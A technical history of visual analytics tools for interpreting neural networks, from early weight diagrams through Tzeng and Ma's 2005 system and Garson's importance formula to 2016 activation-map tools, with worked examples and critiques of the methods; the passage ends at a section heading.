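# Visual analytics tools for interpreting neural networks, from Tzeng and Ma (2005) to DQNViz

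## Neural networks, visual analytics and the first diagrams of weights

An artificial neural network is a program that uses many simple units to turn numbers into other numbers, and it learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Visual analytics tools for neural networks are interactive displays that let people explore what a trained network does with its data, find faults in the network and decide what to change. These tools developed from diagrams made in the 1980s and 1990s, when researchers often had only networks small enough to draw.

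### A network small enough to compute by hand

In a feed-forward network, numbers pass in one direction, from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer. The layers are made up of nodes, also called neurons. Each connection between two nodes has a weight, a number that multiplies the value passing along it. A hidden node adds up the weighted values it receives and applies a transfer function to the sum. In *Opening the Black Box*, Tzeng and Ma (2005) used the common sigmoid function, $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. Without a nonlinear function like this one, the whole network would compute only weighted sums of its inputs. A node's output for a given input is called its activation.

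Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden nodes (H1 and H2) and one output. The inputs are 1 and 0.5, the weights into H1 are 2 and −1, and the weights into H2 are −1 and 3. H1 receives 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so its activation is f(1.5) = 0.818. H2 receives −1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5, so its activation is f(0.5) = 0.622. The weights from H1 and H2 to the output node are 2 and −2, so the output node receives 2 × 0.818 − 2 × 0.622 = 0.39 and outputs f(0.39) = 0.596. If an output above 0.5 means "yes", this result is a "yes" by a small margin.

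If the right answer was 1, the network is off by about 0.4. Training reduces such errors. The usual algorithm, back-propagation, calculates which direction of small change in each weight would reduce the error, then changes the weights accordingly. If the error is measured as half the squared difference and the step size is 1, the weight from H1 to the output rises from 2 to 2.08 and the weight from H2 rises from −2 to −1.94. Those two changes alone raise the output to 0.62. Training starts from random weights and repeats this step over many examples until the error falls below a threshold. The user can then give the network new cases.

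How much a weight matters depends on the weights after it and on the data, and the list of finished weights doesn't include the data. The largest weight is the 3 between the second input and H2, but it would have almost no effect on the output if the weight from H2 to the output were 0.01 instead of −2. It would also have little effect if the second input never rose above 0.01. The weight of 2 from the first input to H1 has a clear effect when that input is 1, but much less at higher values, because the sigmoid flattens out at its ends. When the first input is 5, H1 receives 9.5 and its activation is above 0.9999, so a further rise to 6 barely changes it.

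A patient reader can still trace everything in a network with six weights. A network that takes in a picture of 28 by 28 pixels and has 100 hidden nodes has 78,400 weights in its first layer alone. People call such a network a black box because, although anyone with the file can look up every weight, the numbers offer, in Tzeng and Ma's words, "no direct clues as to how the task is performed". They saw two practical problems with this. Many scientists and engineers hesitate to use networks because they need methods that they can understand and validate. Designers often choose the size of the hidden layer, the learning rate and much else by trial and error.

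### Visual analytics, linked views and projection

The term "visual analytics" is about as old as Tzeng and Ma's paper. Wong, Rose and colleagues recount in *Walking the Path* that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory set up a research centre for the subject in 2004, under the US Department of Homeland Security. A year later, a panel led by the centre defined it as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". That definition is broad, and Keim, Andrienko and colleagues (2008), in *Visual Analytics*, proposed a more specific one that requires combining automated analysis with interactive displays. On their account, ordinary visualization work need not serve an analytical task or use advanced algorithms. A visual analytics system should automate what a machine does well, identify where automation stops working, and leave the rest to a person.

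In practice, visual analytics means analysis by a person who works with linked interactive displays, usually combined with automatic computation. Linked views are several displays of the same data in which selecting items in one highlights them in the others. The technique is older than the term "visual analytics". Becker and Cleveland (1987), in *Brushing Scatterplots*, described a rectangle that the analyst moves across a plot with the mouse to highlight, delete or label the points under it. SAS's *Brushing Observations*, a page of instructions for statistical software, gives an example in which an analyst wants to find students who did badly on the SAT, the American college admission test, but earned good grades. One plot shows each student's mathematics score against the verbal score. The analyst drags a rectangle over the corner where both are low, and the same students are highlighted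 in the other plots. In a plot of grades, most of the highlighted points might be near the bottom, with a few near the top. Those few are the students the analyst is looking for, and the first plot alone could not identify them because it doesn't show grades. An analyst can find the pictures that a network gets wrong in the same way, by plotting pictures instead of students and the network's answers instead of grades.

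Scatterplots have two axes, though, and a hidden layer may have hundreds of nodes, each producing an activation for every input. A projection places such many-dimensional items on a plane, keeping similar ones close together where possible, but some information is lost. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main methods. Principal component analysis uses the plane on which the points spread out most. Multidimensional scaling preserves the distances between all pairs as closely as possible. The popular methods t-SNE and UMAP focus on preserving each item's neighbours, and people use them mainly to look for clusters.

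How much a projection can hide is easiest to see in t-SNE, because the reason fits in one formula. The method begins by giving item j a similarity to item i:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two items and $\sigma_i$ sets the width of item i's neighbourhood. The method then arranges points on the plane so that their similarities match these as closely as possible. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and each term in the denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels, so the similarities and the picture stay the same. With C = 1,000, for example, two items at squared distances of 1 and 9 from a third would be at 1,001 and 1,009, almost equally far away, but the picture would not change.

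Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that a map with well-separated clusters can come from data with hardly any separation between them. The order of the distances stays the same, so near neighbours are still near neighbours, but readers cannot tell from the map how strongly the data are clustered. They also proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the rest, and they made a clear two-cluster picture disappear by adding a single point at the centre of the data.

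*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that analysts commonly read the gaps between clusters as real distances, even in projections that do not preserve distances. De Bodt and colleagues defend projections as a way to raise hypotheses, including ones no analyst had thought to look for, provided that someone then tests them by other means. The same standard is fair for most of what people find with visual analytics tools.

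### Drawing the weights

By the early 1990s there were enough ways of drawing neural networks for Craven and Shavlik (1992) to survey them in *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*. They argued that pictures were useful because a network encodes what it has learned in many real-valued parameters, which are hard to understand as numbers.

The Hinton diagram draws every weight as a square, white for positive and black for negative, with an area proportional to the size of the weight. For H2 in the example above, it would have a black square for the −1, a white square with three times the area for the 3, and above them a black square for the output weight of −2. The diagram is compact and can show what a single node responds to. But it does not show which nodes are connected, so it is hard to see how they work together. People also judge areas less accurately than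 lengths, according to *Preliminary Research*, in which the project that produced the tool Nvis reviewed earlier displays.

Wejchert and Tesauro, in *Neural Network Visualization*, introduced the bond diagram to restore the connections between nodes. Nodes are circles, and triangles point from each node towards the nodes it connects to. The length of a triangle shows the size of the weight, and the area of a circle shows the node's threshold, a constant that shifts the sum before the sigmoid and that the small example left out. Wejchert and Tesauro trained networks on simple logical tasks and watched the triangles grow. One task was majority, in which the network should output 1 only if more than half of the inputs are on. The finished diagram had triangles of nearly equal length and one large circle at the output, so a reader can see that the network counts the inputs that are on and compares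 the total with a threshold.

A harder task was to recognise whether a row of six inputs was symmetric about its middle. The weights formed a hierarchy, strongest on the outermost pair of inputs and weaker on the others. A node can detect symmetry this way if the two inputs in each mirrored pair have weights of equal size and opposite sign. The weighted inputs of a symmetric row then sum to zero, and because the pairs differ in strength, a mismatch in one cannot cancel a mismatch in another. Which pair was strongest depended on the random starting weights, so training on the same task can produce different sets of weights that solve it.

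Wejchert and Tesauro also wanted to see learning as it happened, so they devised the trajectory diagram, an early projection. Each weight has a spoke radiating from a centre. Adding the values along the spokes as vectors gives a point on the plane, which moves as training changes the weights. The projection loses much of the information in the weights. With three spokes at equal angles, for example, the weights (1, 1, 1) and (5, 5, 5) both land exactly on the centre. Wejchert and Tesauro knew that a point did not identify a unique set of weights, and used the diagram to compare paths. In successful runs on the symmetry task, the two hidden nodes followed matching or opposite paths. In failed runs, one of them usually took a different path early in training, because its weights had the wrong signs and the algorithm could not correct them. From these paths, they suggested starting the nodes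 off in the right directions.

Hyperplane diagrams show how each hidden node divides all possible inputs into those that push its activation above one half and those that push it below. With two inputs the border is a line and with three it is a plane, as *Representing the Input Space at the Hidden Units* explains. With more than three inputs, the border can't be drawn this way. For H1 above, the line is where twice the first input equals the second, and the input (1, 0.5) lies on the side where activation is above one half. Pratt and Nicodemus (1994), in *Case studies in the use of a hyperplane animator*, recommended watching two-input networks in this geometric form to develop ideas about learning.

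The most ambitious of these displays was Nvis, an interactive tool that showed a network's connections and weights and could also follow a population of networks in training (Streeter, Ward and Alvarez, *NVIS*, 2001). It trained the networks with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best networks of each generation and makes slightly altered copies of them, and it displayed their family trees. Users could change the settings during training.

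An episode from its development shows how a faulty diagram can mislead. In a network trained to tell whether four bits contain an odd number of ones, the developer noticed that two of the five hidden nodes appeared to have output weights of zero. Removing them made training faster, and so did removing a third. The weights later turned out to have looked like zero only because of a bug in the drawing code. After the bug was fixed, pruning by eye gave no decisive results.

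### Too many lines and too little data

All these diagrams worked poorly for large networks. On their ordinary workstation, Wejchert and Tesauro could interact in real time only with networks of up to about 30 weights, and faster machines did not reduce the clutter. An early Nvis prototype, which connected every node to every other, had the same problem. *Preliminary Research* shows it with 15, 30 and 60 nodes, which means 105, 435 and 1,770 pairs to connect. Tzeng and Ma acknowledged that Nvis could handle larger networks than its predecessors, but found the picture too complex to understand when there were many weights. They also objected that it drew each weight according to its own value, even though a small weight in the next layer can cancel the effect of a large one.

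Tzeng and Ma also complained that earlier researchers had mostly studied the network in isolation and left out the data. This was slightly overstated, since Nvis drew each node's activation as a circle inside the node, and a commercial program called EasyNN used small bar charts for the same purpose. But such drawings show one case at a time, while a trained network's patterns of behavior, including its faults, appear over many cases. A bond diagram shows weights without any data. However well it is drawn, it leaves out part of the explanation, because a weight's effect depends on the values passing through it. Tzeng and Ma therefore let the user select some data and redraw the network for that selection.

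Later tools differ most in where they get their evidence. Some look inside the network, as Rauber, Fadel and colleagues did in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, where they used projections to show how a network's internal representations of its inputs relate to each other, and how its neurons do. Tools such as DQNViz watch the behaviour of an agent, a program that learns by acting, over thousands of moves in a game. (Its agents are deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of each possible action.)

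Other tools, such as Manifold, use only a model's inputs and outputs. *Visualizing the Function Computed by a Feedforward Neural Network* (Plate et al., 2000) had already taken this approach, plotting how a network's estimate of lung cancer risk changed with smoking and drinking. Because the method does not use the weights, it works with any predictive model but cannot identify which neuron is responsible for an error. NeuralCubes, by contrast, helps users understand a data set rather than a model. It trains a neural network to answer queries about the data quickly enough for an interactive display.

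## How Tzeng and Ma drew a network together with its data

Tzeng and Ma tried their displays on networks that picked out tissue in a head scan and filtered spam. The scan was a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan, a three-dimensional grid of small cubes, or voxels, each with a brightness value. The user marks some voxels that belong to the brain and some that don't, and the network learns from these to classify every voxel in the scan. It takes in 11 numbers for each voxel: its brightness, its gradient magnitude (how sharply brightness changes there), the brightness of its six neighbours, and its x, y and z position.

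### What changes when the user selects data

The user sees the scan and the network together. When the user clicks a voxel in a slice of the scan, the tool feeds that voxel through the network and updates the drawing. Input and output nodes are coloured by value, with blue for low, yellow for middling and pink for high. Lines between inputs and hidden nodes are wider for connections that matter more. Tzeng and Ma concentrated on these first-layer lines because they connect to inputs the user already understands, such as brightness and position. To account for the next layer, they multiplied each first-layer weight by the weight from the same hidden node to the output, so a large weight followed by a tiny one gives a thin line.

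They probed two voxels this way. For one at the lower left of a slice, the output node's colour meant "not brain", and the lines showed that position and brightness were the main reasons. For one inside the brain, almost every input visibly contributed to the result, with the exception of gradient magnitude. A Hinton or bond diagram would have been the same for both voxels, because the trained network was the same.

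The description of this view is incomplete, though. The product of two weights is the same whichever voxel the user clicks, so it can't make a line thick for one voxel and thin for another. The calculation must also use the voxel's values, but Tzeng and Ma give a rule for that only in their second view, where the user selects a region of the scan or a whole data set.

In the second view, the size of an input node represents its importance and the size of a hidden node represents its contribution to the output. Lines below a threshold disappear. Because a node no longer has a single value to set its colour, the colour of an input node combines the mean of the selected data with their standard deviation, a measure of spread. According to the text, the red component rises with the mean, the green component rises as the spread falls, and the blue stays constant. An input that is high in nearly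 every selected case should therefore be yellow, a mix of red and green. The caption to the colour key describes such a node as red. It also says a green node has a low mean and a high spread, although under the rule in the text a high spread reduces green. In both versions red goes with a high mean and green with a low one, but they conflict on spread, so a user couldn't safely read the spread from the colours.

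### Garson's formula on a small network

The importance of an input comes from a method that David Garson published in 1991. For input i, hidden node j and output o, Tzeng and Ma give it in four steps:

$$c_{ijo} = w_{ij}\,w_{jo}, \qquad r_{ijo} = \frac{|c_{ijo}|}{\sum_{k}|c_{kjo}|}, \qquad S_i = \sum_j r_{ijo}, \qquad RI_i = \frac{S_i}{\sum_k S_k}$$

The first step multiplies the two weights along a path. The second divides the size of that product by the total for all paths through the same hidden node, which gives each input's share of that node. The third adds up each input's shares across all the hidden nodes, and the fourth rescales these totals so that they sum to 1. The shares from the second step set the line widths, and the rescaled totals set the sizes of the input nodes.

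In the network from the previous section, for example, the weights into H1 are 2 and −1, the weights into H2 are −1 and 3, and the weights from H1 and H2 to the output are 2 and −2. The products through H1 are 4 for the first input and −2 for the second, so the inputs' shares of H1 are 0.67 and 0.33. The products through H2 are 2 and −6, which gives shares of 0.25 and 0.75. The shares add up to 0.92 for the first input and 1.08 for the second, or 46% and 54% of the total importance after rescaling.

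If the weight from H2 to the output changes from −2 to 0.01, as in the previous section, nearly everything passes through H1, where the first input has twice the weight of the second. The formula still gives 46% and 54%, because the weight from H2 appears in both the numerator and the denominator of H2's shares and cancels. Tzeng and Ma had criticised Nvis for ignoring the next layer's weights, but the formula they printed also leaves them out.

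Ding, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, point out the same cancellation, and their network shows that it can matter in practice. They trained it to predict how fast a pair of enzymes removes a dye, given the ratio of the two enzymes, the amount of dye and the amount of product. With the cancelling formula, the amount of dye came first at 52% and the enzyme ratio last at 21%. With a modified formula, which multiplies each hidden node's shares by the size of its outgoing weight before adding them up, the ratio came first at 55% and the dye fell to 38%. The results differ because, in the weights they list, one of the six hidden nodes has an outgoing weight of 12.8 and none of the others exceeds 0.7, yet the cancelling formula counts all six equally. In the small example with the weight of 0.01,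 the modified formula gives 66% and 34%, close to what one would expect from H1 alone.

### Dividing where the argument calls for multiplying

None of this involves data yet. Tzeng and Ma noticed that two inputs can influence a result equally but have very different weights, because an input with small values needs larger weights to have the same effect. To correct for this, they divided each first-layer weight by the mean of its input over the selected data.

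The argument is right, but it implies multiplying each weight by the input's average, not dividing. Suppose one input averages 0.1 and has a weight of 10, while another averages 1 and has a weight of 1. Multiplying gives 1 for both, which is correct because each adds 1 to the hidden node's sum on average. Dividing gives 100 and 1, so the tenfold difference in weights that Tzeng and Ma wanted to correct for becomes a hundredfold difference.

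The choice between multiplying and dividing changes the picture in the example network. If the selected case has inputs of 1 and 0.5, multiplying before applying Garson's formula gives importances of 60% and 40%, while dividing gives 32% and 68%, so the other input's node would be larger on the screen. Division also fails when an input averages zero.

Perhaps their program multiplied and only the write-up is wrong. The spam example gives a weak reason to doubt that, because one word is missing from most of the selected emails but still has a medium-sized node. Multiplying by a mean close to zero would shrink that node unless its weights were unusually large.

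People who remove weights from large language models to make them cheaper to run have since tested the multiplying version on a large scale. The usual rule had been to remove the smallest weights. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, object that a small weight on a large input can add more to a neuron's sum than a large weight on a small input. They score each weight as

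$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where the second factor is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over some sample text. (Here i is the receiving neuron and j the input.) *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) sets out the difference compactly: the old rule keeps the sum of the squared weights it removes as small as possible, and the new one first multiplies each squared weight by the average square of its input.

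Sun and colleagues removed half the weights from a version of the LLaMA language model with 7 billion parameters. Its average accuracy on seven tasks was 60.0% before pruning, 46.9% after pruning by weight size and 54.2% after pruning by their score. For the 65-billion-parameter version, the figures were 67.0%, 62.7% and 66.7%. Some of the gain may come from comparing each weight only with others feeding the same neuron, which they also did. Still, the data clearly belong in the numerator. Squaring the inputs also avoids a problem with multiplying by their mean, which would make an input that is 5 half the time and −5 the other half look unimportant because it averages zero.

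Dividing a weight is appropriate when converting units. People often rescale inputs by their spread before training, and Niño-Adan, Portillo and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Influence on ANN-Based Models Performance*, divide the trained weights by that spread to recover the weights on the original inputs. If an input has a spread of 50 and its weight is 1 after rescaling, its weight is 0.02 per original unit. This conversion doesn't depend on how large the input is in the selected data.

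### Missing signs and oversized hidden nodes

Garson's method takes absolute values, so it can't distinguish an input that raises the output from one that lowers it. In the example network, the signed products for the first input add up to 4 + 2 = 6 and those for the second to −2 − 6 = −8, so raising the first input pushes the answer towards "yes" and raising the second pushes it towards "no". The two inputs' nodes would be nearly the same size, and nothing would show that their effects are opposite. Tzeng and Ma raised this objection themselves in their review of earlier work, but kept the absolute values.

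They used a simpler measure for hidden nodes, feeding the mean of the selected data through the first layer and sizing each hidden node by its share of the total activation. They justified this by saying that the sigmoid of the hidden nodes' sum equals the network's output, which holds only if every outgoing weight is 1. With inputs of 1 and 0.5, H1 and H2 have activations of 0.818 and 0.622. The sigmoid of their sum is 0.81, but the network's actual output is 0.596. H2's share would be 43% whether its outgoing weight were −2, 0.01 or zero.

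*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) also starts from Garson's idea but includes the outgoing path, because a hidden unit with an outgoing weight of zero cannot affect the output. It measures a unit's influence by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and adding the products. Activation alone can also mislead because a node that is always on looks large in Tzeng and Ma's drawing but does not help distinguish one input from another. *Shannon observables* (2025) removed single neurons from a network and measured the loss of accuracy. Neither the average size of a neuron's activation nor its variation consistently indicated the loss, because most of the neurons were close to the limit of their range for almost every input.

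### The scan of the head

The reported results are more sensible than these faults would suggest. Tzeng and Ma first trained a network to separate the head from the rest of the scan, and selected all the training examples of the head. Brightness came out as by far the most important input, which is right because brightness alone is enough to separate the head. A second network detected boundaries between materials, which by definition have a high gradient magnitude. Its most important inputs were gradient magnitude and the neighbouring voxels. Both results are useful checks, but they are easy ones, and a cruder measure might have passed them too.

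Tzeng and Ma also removed the four hidden nodes that looked least important in the boundary network. Classification then took 15% less computation, and the result differed from the original by only about 0.5%. They don't report what happens when four nodes are removed at random, so it's unclear how much the display helped. Networks often have nodes they can do without. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then removed the 160 that contributed least. Performance didn't drop in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, and dropped only slightly in those trained without one, though they had a much better guide to which neurons to remove, described below. If the 0.5% in Tzeng and Ma's result is a share of all voxels, it may also understate the effect on the boundary, which is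 thin. If the boundary made up 5% of the voxels, the change could affect a tenth of it.

The paper's best check concerns a brain tissue network with 11 inputs and 20 hidden nodes. Its drawing showed no lines from brightness or gradient magnitude, because those connections fell below the threshold. Tzeng and Ma then trained networks on different sets of inputs and plotted the error during training. With only brightness and gradient magnitude, the error levelled off at a high value, so more training wouldn't have helped. Adding the neighbours lowered the error, but it stayed fairly high until they also added position. Leaving out brightness and gradient magnitude made little difference as long as the neighbours and position stayed in.

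This supports the drawing with evidence from outside it, which is rare in the paper. The curves show that the two inputs weren't needed for the task, at least on the training data, but the original network might still have used them. A network trained without an input can learn to get the same information from other inputs. Here, the gradient can be calculated from the neighbouring voxels, which are also usually about as bright as the voxel itself.

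When Tzeng and Ma varied the size of the hidden layer, they also found that small networks relied more on brightness and gradient magnitude than on the neighbouring voxels, while larger ones did the reverse. They suggest that a small network can't learn the more complex relationships among neighbouring voxels, so it relies on the direct cues. If so, the importance of an input depends partly on the network, and a scientist who wants to learn about brains from such a picture should try more than one network.

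### The spam filter

For a larger test, they used 400 training emails, 117 of them spam, and 200 test emails, 61 of them spam. The network had 82 inputs, each standing for a term in the email, and 100 hidden nodes, which makes 8,200 lines in the first layer. The drawing shows the network with some of the training spam selected.

The nodes for "free" and "need" were large, and Tzeng and Ma concluded that these words were important for telling spam from ordinary email. The node for "http" was red because nearly all the selected spam contained the term, but the node was smaller because ordinary emails contain links too. The node for "information" was tiny, and the word appeared about equally often in both kinds of email. The node for "problem" was medium-sized, and most of the spam lacked the word.

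Without signs, the drawing doesn't show whether a large node for "need" means that the word makes the network more likely or less likely to classify an email as spam. The colour shows how often the word appears in the selected spam, so the user would have to select the ordinary emails as well and compare. "Problem" seems to be evidence that an email is not spam, but the drawing can't show this.

The paper gives no accuracy for the filter, so readers can't tell how much it improved on the 69.5% that a program would score by calling every test email legitimate. Tzeng and Ma also didn't repeat the check they had made on brain tissue, which they could have done by, for example, training a filter without "need". With so few spam emails, some of the large nodes may reflect chance patterns in the sample.

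The full drawing is already cluttered at 82 inputs, as Tzeng and Ma admit. To fix this, they took out the input nodes and arranged them on a panel, with words rare in spam on the left and words common in spam on the right. The panel is much easier to read, but it shows only the words, without the hidden nodes or connections.

### Finding the cases the network is unsure about

The other displays don't depend on Garson's formula and are more reliable. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, with one class at each end, and Tzeng and Ma interpreted outputs near the middle as uncertainty. They used parallel coordinates to find which voxels had such outputs. The chart gives each variable its own vertical axis, places the axes side by side, and draws each data point as a line that crosses every axis at the point's value for that variable. The line for a voxel with low brightness, a high gradient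 and a high z position would cross the first axis near the bottom and the next two near the top. The chart can show more than two variables without projecting them, so a user can read actual values from it.

The last axis showed the output. One chart showed the training examples, with red lines for brain and light blue lines for everything else. A second showed the results for the entire scan, with dark blue lines for the voxels that were hard for the network to classify. All the dark blue lines had high z positions, but the training examples had only low ones. The user had marked voxels in only one part of the head, so the network had to classify the rest without examples from it.

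This is the most useful discovery in the paper. Tzeng and Ma identify a specific fault, give a likely cause and recommend marking some voxels with high z positions. They don't report having done so, so the paper doesn't show that this fixes the fault. The discovery also depended on some luck. The gap was in a single variable, so it left an empty stretch on one axis. If the training set had included bright voxels and high voxels but no voxels that were both, every axis would have looked well covered. The network's outputs also happened to be uncertain in the region missing from its training data. A network can instead give a wrong output close to 0 or 1 for unfamiliar data, and those lines would not be dark blue.

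The user can also view the uncertainty of the classification on the scan itself. On a single slice, pink and blue mark the voxels that the network assigns firmly to one class or the other, and yellow and green mark the uncertain ones. In a three-dimensional image, these colours were misleading because the program estimates values between neighbouring voxels to draw a smooth surface. If a brain voxel has an output of 0.98 and the voxel next to it has 0.03, the point halfway between them gets about 0.5 and is coloured as uncertain. As a result, a thin yellow-green layer covered the whole brain, though the network classified the voxels on both sides of it with high certainty.

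Tzeng and Ma corrected this by treating opacity and colour separately. The opacity of a point still comes from the estimated value there, which keeps the surface smooth. The colour comes from a point one voxel away, in the opposite direction to the surface normal (the line at right angles to the surface). In the example, the point halfway between the two voxels would take its colour from well inside the brain, where the output is near 1. The false skin disappeared, and larger uncertain areas remained visible. The correction probably has a drawback that they don't discuss. It could also hide real uncertainty in the network's output in a layer one voxel thick at the edge of the brain, where one would expect many of the difficult voxels to be.

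Tzeng and Ma ran no user study. They operated the displays themselves and reported what they saw, so the paper has no evidence that someone else would find the missing samples, or find them faster than with a table of errors. They conclude that the pictures cannot explain the learning but provide "pointers to the user" for applying the network better.

### What later work found about importance and weights

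Ecologists had been using Garson's method for years when Olden, Joy and Death (2004) published a serious test of it, *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, shortly before Tzeng and Ma's paper. They generated data in which they knew how much each input mattered, trained networks on the data and compared the estimated rankings with the true ones. Summing the signed products of the weights, as in the 6 and −8 above, gave an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's scored lowest.

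Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, argued that most such comparisons had methodological flaws. Fischer ran another simulation and got the opposite result, with Garson's method doing better than the signed sum in every sample.

Simple examples can favour either method. If an input reaches two otherwise identical hidden nodes with a weight of 10 each, and the nodes have outgoing weights of 1 and −1, they cancel and the input has no effect. The signed sum is correctly 10 − 10 = 0, while Garson's method counts both paths in full. But if we add 5 to one node's weighted input and subtract 5 from the other's, the difference between their activations is about 0.99 when the input is 0 and almost nothing when it is 2 or −2. The input now matters a great deal, yet the signed sum is still zero. The signed sum should therefore do better in simulations where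 inputs only push the output one way, and Garson's method in those where effects rise and then fall. This may be part of the reason for the disagreement, and neither formula is reliable for a network whose behaviour one doesn't already understand.

Both formulas can also give different importance values when training starts from different weights. Luíza da Costa, Dias de Lima and Barbosa (2021), in *Evaluation of feature selection methods based on artificial neural network weights*, tested how well the resulting rankings agree. They found that Garson's method and the signed sum were fairly stable on artificial data but considerably less so on real data. The size of a node in a drawing could therefore change if someone trained the same network again.

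More recently, researchers have tested whether large weights matter at all by altering a network and measuring what it loses. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, set weights in image classifiers to zero one at a time and recorded the change in accuracy. At most about 25% of the largest 10% of weights were also among the most important 10%, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Large weights did matter, since some ways of disturbing the largest 10% reduced accuracy by 45–80%, compared with 3–7% for weights chosen at random. But about a third of those large weights had very little effect. When the researchers removed the weights and retrained the network, the permanent damage came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1%.

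Dixit and colleagues did something similar for whole neurons, which is closer to what Tzeng and Ma drew. They removed many different combinations of hidden neurons from their digit classifiers and calculated each neuron's average contribution to accuracy. In networks of up to about 50 hidden neurons, trained without a penalty on large weights, a neuron's contribution barely correlated with the average size of its weights. The correlation was higher in larger networks. With a penalty, it was high at every size, especially when the penalty was the kind that drives many weights to zero. Weight drawings are therefore easiest to read for small networks, but weights were the poorest guide to a neuron's contribution in small networks trained without a penalty. Dixit and colleagues suggest that when a network has no spare neurons, every neuron contributes and the sizes of the weights carry little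 information.

Other measures use the data directly. One is the derivative of the output with respect to each input, which Tzeng and Ma described in their review. In the example network, inputs of 1 and 0.5 give derivatives of about 0.26 and −0.41, whose signs show the direction of each input's effect. With the same weights but inputs of 5 and 0.5, the derivatives shrink to 0.006 and −0.019 because the sigmoids have flattened out. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) warns that averaging the derivatives would mislead the user when an input has a strong effect in a few cases and a weak effect in most, because its average will be low.

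Another approach is to disturb an input and see how much the results change. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, proposed randomising the inputs one at a time. Tzeng and Ma had considered methods that alter the inputs but rejected them because running the network many times took too much computation. This is no longer a problem for networks of this size. Shuffling each of the 82 terms once across the 200 test emails would take 16,400 runs of the spam filter, or about 136 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a second.

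Researchers still use Garson's method. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* applies a method under Garson's name to survey data, but the formula it prints is not Garson's. *Interpretable Artificial Neural Network Models for Predicting Anti-Adalimumab Immune Complex*, a study of patients with Crohn's disease, uses Garson's method to explain one neural network and input shuffling to explain others. Shuffling would also have suited Tzeng and Ma's region view. An input that hardly varies within the selected region would get a small node, even if its weights were large, and the node would grow when the user selected a region where the input affected the output.

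## Two 2016 systems for image classifiers that map activations and group neurons

The first layer of Tzeng and Ma's spam filter had 8,200 connections, already too many to read as lines in a diagram. By 2016, image classifiers had millions. That year, Rauber and colleagues left the connections out and drew maps of images and of neurons. CNNVis, a system from Tsinghua University, kept the network diagram but drew groups of neurons instead of single ones.

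### Why a convolutional network is too big to draw

A convolutional network searches for the same small patterns all over an image. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016) explain in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a window of weights, usually called a filter, slides across the image, and at each position the network multiplies the pixels under the window by the weights and adds up the results. The weights stay the same at every position, so a filter that responds to vertical edges will detect them in any part of the image.

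The network then applies an activation function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Pooling layers shrink the result by keeping only the largest value in each small region. After several rounds of this, the network has fully connected layers, where every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. The last of these layers gives a probability for each class. Filters in early layers respond to stripes, corners and patches of colour, while those in later layers respond to larger things such as wheels or faces.

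Sharing weights in a convolutional network saves memory but doesn't make the network easier to draw. The network that Rauber and colleagues trained on small colour pictures has 32 filters in its first layer, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, for a total of 864 weights. But each filter has a neuron at each of 1,024 positions, so the layer has 32,768 neurons and about 880,000 incoming lines. Near the end of the network, 4,096 values feed a layer of 512 neurons, which adds another 2.1 million lines. Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues concluded in *DeepEyes* (2018) that, at this scale, diagrams of nodes and lines were useful mainly for teaching.

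### A map of images before and after training

When a network processes an image, the activations in one layer can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Rauber and colleagues collected these points for 2,000 test images, projected them onto a plane with t-SNE and coloured each one by its true class. (Zahavy and colleagues made similar maps of game states.) Triangles marked misclassified images, and users could select points to see the corresponding images.

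They used three standard image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). For each, they trained a convolutional network and a simpler one with four fully connected hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. To score a map, they calculated the share of each point's six nearest neighbours on the plane that belonged to the same class as the point. If ten equally common classes were scattered at random, the average would be about 10%.

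The handwritten digits scored 89% when projected directly from their pixels. Rauber and colleagues expected the last hidden layer of an untrained network to do much worse, but it scored 84%, probably because its random weights mostly keep similar inputs similar and so preserve structure already in the pixels. After training, the score was 98%. Well-separated clusters are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything, unless a map of the untrained network looks worse.

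It did look much worse for the house numbers. The plain network scored 21% before training and 67% after. The trained network's first hidden layer reached only 53%, so the later layers had improved the separation. The convolutional network's last hidden layer scored 85%, and that network classified 93.8% of test images correctly, against 77.4% for the plain network.

The maps also helped the researchers check individual images. The convolutional network misclassified only two images in a sample of its SVHN training data, and when the researchers selected them, they found that one had the wrong label. Two 7s that the network classified correctly appeared among the 1s on the map. Rauber and colleagues suspected that the network's last layer had memorised these exceptions and would fail on similar new images, but they did not test this.

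### Light digits, dark digits

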